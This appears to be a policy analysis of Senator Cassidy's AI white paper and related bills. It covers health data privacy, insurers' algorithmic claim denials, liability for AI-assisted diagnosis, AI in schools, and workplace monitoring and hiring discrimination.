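Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, S. 3097, on 4 November 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The Petrie-Flom Center explains that the bill would protect health information outside HIPAA based on the type of information rather than who holds it. People could see, correct, move and delete the data that companies hold on them, and companies would need written permission to sell it. The bill would also forbid anyone who received anonymized health data from re-identifying the people in it, as in the bone cancer example.

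The bill would also cover location histories that show, for instance, an hour inside an addiction clinic. In 2024 Cassidy had wanted a general privacy law to deal with location data. He kept to his earlier view that federal rules should set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, which AHIP did not want. The American Hospital Association had also asked him to strengthen HIPAA's power to override state law, according to its *Cassidy proposes ways to strengthen health data privacy*.

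S. 3097 leaves most of the detail to HHS and the FTC, which would have 18 months to write the rules. People could not sue over violations. The Petrie-Flom Center doubts that ambitious rules would survive in court, because in June 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the final version of the reproductive health rule. S. 3097 would at least give HHS explicit authority, which the judge found it lacked in that case.

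One clause of the bill directly addresses AI and HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which tells organizations to use or share no more patient data than a task requires. The standard is hard to apply to AI because developers usually want as much data as they can get. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the bill, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, describes the clause as an order to HHS to issue guidance. But *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, by the health data company Sahha, quotes text from the version the committee approved that requires binding regulations within a year of enactment. These regulations would cover data used to train, develop, validate, modify or operate a model. According to Sahha, the committee also removed a requirement that apps warn users before generating data that HIPAA does not protect, such as step counts. Cassidy had recommended such a warning in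 2024.

The committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *CDC, public health preparedness nominees advance in Senate* (2026), and sent it to the full Senate on 4 August. Neither chamber has passed it, and it will lapse unless both do so by early January. The Senate has passed a separate Cassidy bill on health care cybersecurity by unanimous consent, as Greig (2026) reported in October in *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill*. That bill would require basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

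### Algorithms and coverage decisions

Cassidy is more hopeful about AI in administration, which he says consumes 15–30% of health spending. Physicians spend almost nine hours a week on it. He cites a hospital system that used AI to schedule surgery, which cut physicians' overtime by 10% and improved operating room use by 19%. He also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could cut national health spending by 5–10%. If all of those savings came from administration, AI would have to eliminate between a sixth and two thirds of administrative costs. But the estimate also includes savings in clinical care, so it supports automating paperwork less strongly than it appears to in Cassidy's paper.

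Cassidy warns that insurers can save money by paying for less care, as well as by processing requests faster, and gives two examples. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims in batches without reading them. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In July 2023, STAT reported on an algorithm that a UnitedHealth company used in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. The algorithm predicted how long patients would need care after leaving the hospital, and employees objected internally to the resulting denials.

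AHIP replied that insurers generally use AI only to approve requests for prior authorization, in which an insurer agrees to pay before treatment. It said insurers automate denials only in clear-cut cases, such as when they do not cover the patient, and that patients can still appeal. AHIP gave no figures, and its reply did not address Cassidy's examples, neither of which was mainly about prior authorization. Cigna's doctors were rejecting bills for care patients had already received, and UnitedHealth's algorithm influenced when payment for continuing care would stop.

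AHIP also emphasized that AI supports human decisions and does not replace them. The Federation of American Hospitals (2023), which represents for-profit hospitals, wanted a clinician to make the final decision in many uses of AI, and it listed inappropriate denials by insurers among the risks. But doctors signed Cigna's denials, and human involvement is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has only a second to decide. A better rule would require the reviewer to read the patient's record and give a reason that fits it.

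The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) wanted Congress to treat constitutional due process as the minimum standard for AI in public benefits such as Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Patients would learn that AI played a part in a decision, which criteria it applied, and how to appeal or ask for an exception. NHeLP pointed out that many states' computer systems had checked whether whole households, rather than individuals, still qualified for Medicaid. As a result, children lost coverage they were entitled to because a parent's could not be renewed automatically. Some states did not know their systems worked this way, so a right to an explanation might have exposed the error sooner.

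Due process protects patients less against private insurers, because the Constitution mainly restricts governments. Members of an employer's health plan have to rely on statutes and their contract. Appeals also take energy that sick people may not have. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes AI tools that write appeal letters for patients, some of them for a fee. Hospitals also want AI to help with insurers' authorization processes, so both sides may increasingly use software in disputes over whether a patient gets care.

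### Lawsuits and rules since 2023

Patients sued Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana over algorithmic denials in 2023. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company reversed about 90% of appealed denials. That rate is poor evidence of the algorithm's overall error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. An insurer could avoid that claim by rewording its policies.

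Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A plan therefore cannot stop paying for nursing care just because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave after 14 days.

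Some states have passed their own limits on automated denials. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those employers cover most Americans who have job-based insurance. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. In January 2026, National Health Law Program staff warned that federal AI policy was threatening prior authorization reform.

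The federal government has also begun using AI for prior authorization. Traditional Medicare rarely required approval in advance, but in January 2026 it started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to screen requests for certain services and receive a share of the money they save Medicare. Clinicians must make the final decision to refuse a request, but the payment terms still give the companies a reason to refuse too many, which is the danger Cassidy described in 2023. In July 2026 the Senate defeated a Democratic attempt to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The vote followed party lines, so Cassidy presumably voted to keep the pilot.

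### Who pays for a missed cancer

Cassidy writes that doctors and hospitals need predictable liability rules before they will adopt AI. He lists the original developer, the most recent developer, the clinician and "other party" as those who might be liable, and adds a regulating body in his questions, but he does not choose among them.

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks possible cancers on chest scans. The radiologists complain about false alarms, so the hospital adjusts the software to mark only the most suspicious spots. The software then marks nothing on one woman's scan, and her radiologist trusts it and reports that the scan is clear. A year later, another doctor finds a tumor that was visible on the first scan and has since spread.

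The woman would sue mainly under state law, and she would have to show that the delay harmed her, no matter whom she sued. If the tumor would have killed her anyway, she might win little or no compensation.

If a radiologist trusts AI software and misses a tumor, the patient's simplest claim is against the radiologist, for malpractice. The usual test is whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have seen the tumor. If so, trusting the software is a poor defense, because reading the scan was the radiologist's job. If most radiologists would have missed it too, the claim is weak. The test could also change as AI improves, and ignoring a reliable program may one day be considered negligent.

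The hospital may have to pay for the radiologist's mistake if it employs the radiologist, although many radiologists work for separate groups. The hospital is also the "most recent developer" on Cassidy's list. The woman could argue that the hospital was negligent because it adjusted the software without testing how many more cancers it would miss. She would probably have less success arguing that the hospital sold her a defective product, because courts usually treat hospitals as service providers.

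The vendor would blame the hospital's adjustment. Product liability law often protects a manufacturer when someone else substantially changed the product and the change caused the injury. The woman might answer that the vendor built in the setting, expected hospitals to use it, and failed to warn them of the danger. Vendors can also argue that software is not a "product", and courts have disagreed about this. The Supreme Court has held that FDA premarket approval blocks most state-law claims against a device's maker, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. Nearly all AI devices have come through 510(k), so most vendors lack that defense.

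A claim against the FDA would almost certainly fail, because federal law protects agencies from most suits over their policy judgments.

Running the vendor's original version on the same scan might provide the best evidence. If it marks the tumor, the hospital's adjustment probably caused the miss. Otherwise, the vendor's design looks more suspect. The test works only if someone has kept the old version and a record of the changes, and it would be harder with software that keeps learning. Congress could require such records without deciding who should pay.

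AHIP's answer to Cassidy fits simpler cases than the example. It suggested that a developer could be liable for a defective product and a physician for misusing a safe one, and that courts should start with existing law. But in the example, the product may have been safe until the hospital changed it, and the radiologist used it for its intended purpose. The Federation of American Hospitals accepted that providers are responsible for the care they give and wanted developers to answer for flaws in their tools, which would suit its members, who buy such tools. The Federation also suggested that policy should distinguish hospitals that build their own tools from those that buy them, but the hospital in the example has done some of both.

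HIMSS thought the industry had not agreed on an answer. It proposed an expert panel on standards for retesting models. Such standards would help courts assign liability, though the panel would not assign it itself. If the standards required a hospital to retest software after adjusting it, and this hospital had not, the woman would have a much clearer case.

Congress has not settled the matter either. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would let people sue over violations of its protections, including those against biased algorithms, but it had not advanced beyond introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). It might not help a patient whose cancer the software missed for reasons other than bias. Two bills from 2025 address such injuries more directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from many suits when professionals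 such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers disclose how the tools work and where they fail. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley instead proposed treating AI systems as products and letting people sue the developers in federal court. Under their bill, an organization that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it had developed it, which might include the hospital in the example.

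## AI in schools and workplaces

In his white paper for the Senate HELP Committee, Cassidy proposes no federal rule on AI in education and asks what roles federal, state and local governments should have. His principle of using existing law first is hard to apply to schools because no federal agency decides whether a classroom product helps students learn.

Cassidy is most worried about students' ability to think. A chatbot can write an essay, prepare a debate or construct a proof, and students who let it may never learn to reason for themselves. He writes that AI will be either a shortcut or "an incredible sparring partner". To encourage the second use, he suggests that students criticize an essay written by AI, or ask AI for questions that test their arguments.

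### A university's advisers and a city's ban

Cassidy's main success story is Georgia State University, which uses data to identify students who may drop out, then has advisers and chatbots contact them. In 2003 its graduation rate was 32%, and the rate for students from low-income families was ten percentage points lower than for the rest. Cassidy reports that the overall rate has risen and that income and race no longer predict who graduates. But the university began the advising system only in 2012 and also made other changes, such as giving small grants to students with unpaid bills, so the improvement doesn't show how much AI contributed. Page and Gehlbach (2017) provide better evidence in *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College*. In their randomized trial, admitted students who received the chatbot's messages were about three percentage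 points more likely to enroll.

Cassidy also writes that New York City's public schools have banned ChatGPT on their devices and networks, citing a *Guardian* article from January 2023. But the schools chancellor, David Banks, had dropped the ban in May, before the paper appeared, writing on the education news site Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had led the city to overlook the technology's potential. The reversal supports local control better than the ban did, because a district can correct a mistake much faster than Congress can.

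### What witnesses told the committee

At the committee's October 2025 hearing, Bailey (2025), in *AI and the Future of Learning*, urged schools to treat AI as "a thought partner, rather than a crutch". Bailey is a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and sits on the board of Zearn, which makes math software. He described a trial with 1,800 students in which AI gave human tutors advice as they taught. The advice raised students' mastery of the material by 4 percentage points overall, and by 9 points among students with lower-rated tutors.

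He also cited an experiment with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey, in which AI tutoring improved math performance by up to 127%. But that figure comes from practice problems that students solved with the tutor's help. The experiment, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), gave one group an ordinary chatbot and another a version that offered hints and withheld answers. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as that group.

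Bailey acknowledged that students needed safeguards to retain what they learned, but the results were less encouraging than he suggested. The better tutor avoided the harm but did not raise exam scores. Newer models may teach better than the one in this experiment, though they are also better at doing students' homework for them.

The committee's education subcommittee returned to the subject in June 2026. Mote (2026), who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, testified that about 85% of teachers and 86% of students use generative AI for schoolwork. She cited a Stanford review which found that students, as in Turkey, do better while they have AI and much worse once they lose it. The review found no high-quality causal studies of students' use of AI in American K-12 schools. Bailey's best examples don't fill this gap, since they come from a university, from other countries, or from software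 that helps the tutor.

Mote reported one promising American result. In Duval County, Florida, second graders with an AI tutor were 28 percentage points more likely to reach proficiency in English. Older pupils who received the same amount of tutoring did not improve.

She blamed much of the harm on consumer chatbots, which companies design to please users even though learning requires effort. She wanted strict federal rules for open-ended chatbots and lighter ones for tools such as software that annotates text for dyslexic readers. She also wanted schools to use only products that meet at least the lowest of four federal tiers of evidence. About 40% of products built for education do, compared with 2% of general consumer tools. That tier requires little more than a plausible reason to expect a benefit, so the rule would exclude careless products but wouldn't show that the rest work.

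Senators were concerned about learning, privacy and cognitive effects, according to KOTA Radio's *Lawmakers wrestle over whether AI can make the grade in America's classrooms* (2026). Mote asked Congress to restore the Education Department's Office of Educational Technology, which the department closed in March 2025. Cassidy's white paper relies on that office's 2023 report for its warning that AI can spread convincing errors.

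### What colleges and software companies wanted

The American Council on Education (2023), which represents more than 1,700 colleges and other organizations, asked Congress to set up experimental sites where colleges could test AI in admissions and student support. Such trials could provide evidence about these uses that is missing from Georgia State's graduation rates. The council also asked for research money, training for workers and help for colleges that cannot afford to adopt AI early. It opposed any weakening of the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the 1974 law on student records, and warned that chatbots advising applicants might repeat false advertising by predatory colleges.

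Jester and colleagues wrote on behalf of the Association of American Universities that its member universities were asking many of the same questions as Cassidy. They did not answer his questions one by one. They wanted more federal funding for AI research, including work on ethics and social effects. The universities would receive much of that money, but research whose results no company can sell still needs funding.

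The council reused much of its 2023 comments in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The council's president sent a letter on behalf of 28 associations, posted by AACRAO (2025), the registrars' association. The letter acknowledges the reuse but omits the passage on algorithmic bias, which had quoted the Education Department's warning that tools for catching cheats might discriminate. It also replaces the warning about predatory colleges with a milder one about inaccurate information. The council may have been adapting to a new administration, and one of the 28 associations represents for-profit colleges. The letter adds a request that the government encourage companies to work with groups of colleges, including poorer ones.

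SIIA, the software association, generally wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but it made an exception for schools. It wanted state and local officials to have the knowledge to choose products themselves. Cassidy asked when teachers should reject AI's advice, and SIIA answered by describing a company that uses AI to score student writing. The software sends unusual and borderline answers to human scorers, who also check a random sample, and educators can request a new score. This arrangement is sensible because it can catch errors that no teacher notices.

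SIIA's example for school safety was weaker. SIIA recommended software that scans students' browsing for signs of suicide risk but did not say how often the software is wrong. Mote testified that 65% of teachers are responsible for following up on alerts about students, but only 31% have had formal guidance on keeping the data private.

### Two bills on schools

In September 2025 Cassidy and Democrat Lisa Blunt Rochester cosponsored the *Recommending Artificial Intelligence Standards in Education Act of 2025*, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Ohio Republican Jon Husted. The bill is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI. Federal law already lets states set academic standards in any subject, and the bill would add a clause specifying that these can include standards for AI and other emerging technologies. It would give states no new power, duty or money, although it might prompt some to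 set such standards.

The American Institute of Physics' science policy tracker lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Congress had still passed no AI rules for schools by July 2026 (Turner, 2026, *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools*). By then, 98 teenagers had written their own AI rules for schools at a mock Senate in Boston.

Cassidy introduced a more substantial bill of his own in October 2025, the *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment with AI Act*. FERPA protects information "directly related" to a student. The bill would drop the word "directly" and extend the law to data held by companies that work in coordination with a school. Schools would have to publish the privacy terms of a technology contract for two weeks before signing it. They would also have to forbid the use of students' photographs to train facial recognition unless parents consent.

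FERPA's main penalty is the loss of federal funds, which falls on the school even when a company misuses the data. Cassidy's bill would put companies that break its privacy rules on a public list for five years. Being listed could hurt a company that depends on school contracts but would matter less to one that sells mainly to the public.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on chatbots and children the same week. According to Education Week (2025), the bill appears to allow chatbots designed for learning, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, but to cover ChatGPT and Gemini. Mote later made roughly the same distinction. Cassidy's privacy rules would apply to either kind of chatbot a school bought, but they would not improve how well it teaches.

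### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

In the white paper's labor section, Cassidy identifies three challenges: job displacement, working conditions and discrimination. He is most optimistic about displacement. He cites a World Economic Forum estimate that technology could displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and create 97 million, and writes that most companies' main workforce problem is filling vacancies.

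The Forum published that estimate, a net gain of 12 million jobs, in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In May 2023, four months before Cassidy's paper, a new edition forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, with 69 million created and 83 million lost. The January 2025 edition forecast a net gain of 78 million by 2030, with 170 million created and 92 million lost. The later editions count changes from all causes, so the three forecasts are not strictly comparable, but they vary too much to justify much reassurance or alarm.

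Cassidy was right about vacancies in 2023, when the United States had about 1.5 job openings for every unemployed person. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to roughly one. Higher interest rates probably explain much of that drop, so it is weak evidence about AI's effects.

Studies that compare jobs by their exposure to AI are more useful. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed jobs, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring much. Young Canadians were also having trouble getting jobs that AI barely affects, which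 suggests that a weak economy may explain part of the pattern elsewhere.

The evidence so far contradicts predictions of mass layoffs, but it also shows a weakness in Cassidy's argument. He reassures readers that many job losses will happen through attrition, as workers retire and employers don't replace them. Attrition is much harder on graduates looking for a first job than on people who already have one, and the opportunities those graduates lose don't appear in any count of layoffs.

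Cassidy cites a 2023 study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer support agents became 14% more productive with generative AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call center employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. AI may not be the only cause, but employers may need fewer agents when each one handles more calls.

Cassidy favors retraining and mentions a proposal to let students use Pell Grants, the main federal aid for low-income students, for short job-training programs. Congress enacted a version of this proposal in July 2025, and it took effect a year later. The grants could help a displaced worker learn a new trade, but would be less useful to a graduate who has the right skills and cannot get an interview.

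### Watching workers

Some employers track keystrokes and eye movements or have workers wear sensors. Cassidy notes that there is little federal law on this and that courts have generally allowed monitoring with a valid business purpose. He cites *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled against a man fired over emails he sent on the company's system. Cassidy does not mention the man's claim that the company had promised to keep employees' emails confidential and not to use them as grounds for dismissal. If even such a promise gave him no right to privacy, most monitored workers have very little protection under existing law.

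Monitoring can also protect people. Cassidy reports that the retailer Marks & Spencer cut incidents at a distribution center by 80% after installing cameras with software that detects unsafe behavior. The figure comes from the company and covers a single site. The same cameras could record who takes long breaks, so their effect on workers depends largely on how the employer is allowed to use the footage.

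The white paper asked how employers were preparing for action by the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organize. In an October 2022 memo, the board's general counsel had proposed treating some surveillance as unlawful interference with that right. The acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers.

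Unions have had more success through contracts. Cassidy describes the Hollywood strikes, which were still going on when he published the paper. The writers' agreement that September barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work, and the actors' agreement in November required consent and payment for digital replicas. Most American workers have no union to negotiate such terms for them.

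### A hiring screen that rejects more women

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means intentionally excluding people because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that excludes one group more than others, even unintentionally. Cassidy notes that most concerns about hiring software involve disparate impact.

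Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and its software passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. If the company chose the software because it rejects more women, that is disparate treatment. Suppose instead that the software was trained on past hires and, as a result, gives higher scores to people without career breaks. It isn't given anyone's sex, but more women than men have taken time off to raise children.

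The women's pass rate is two thirds of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so the company would have needed to pass at least 48 women to reach that ratio. This threshold is only a rule of thumb. If six of ten men and four of ten women had passed, the ratio would be the same, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

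The company can still defend the software by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the women can win if the company refused an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer women. Suppose the vendor offers a version that ignores career breaks, passes 55 men and 50 women (a ratio of 0.91), and selects people who do the job just as well. A company that kept the old version would have trouble justifying that choice. But it could not add points to every woman's score, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores by sex or race.

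The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts tests that screen out people with disabilities unless the tests are job-related. Cassidy's example is video interview software that marks down autistic applicants for their eye contact or pauses. Such an applicant may not need statistics about a group to challenge the software. Older applicants have less protection, since two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact.

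### Who enforces discrimination law

Cassidy asks whether technology-neutral discrimination law is enough. SIIA answered that Title VII and similar laws already provide a baseline, though agencies need more expertise and some uses of AI may justify extra rules. That describes the statutes fairly, apart from the gap for older applicants, but they provide a baseline only if someone enforces them.

The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website in January 2025. In April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. In September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of the month. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the president cannot repeal it, and rejected applicants can still sue.

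In the example, however, a rejected woman knows only that she didn't get an interview. She cannot see that the software passed 60 men and 40 women, and she may not know the company used software at all. The EEOC can demand the company's records, while she would have to find a lawyer and sue before she could see them. Losing the agency therefore matters more for hiring software than for a rule everyone can read, such as a minimum height.

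Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has advanced further than most private cases. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none, and he is suing the company instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the law could treat Workday as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim. If Mobley wins, existing law could apply to a developer whose software many employers use.

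States have filled some of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use AI. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep records of those decisions for four years, which would help the woman in the example prove her case. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but delayed it before it took effect.

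The New York City law that Cassidy mentions requires employers to publish yearly audits showing ratios like the 0.67 above, but it does not require them to stop using a tool that scores badly. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while his auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.
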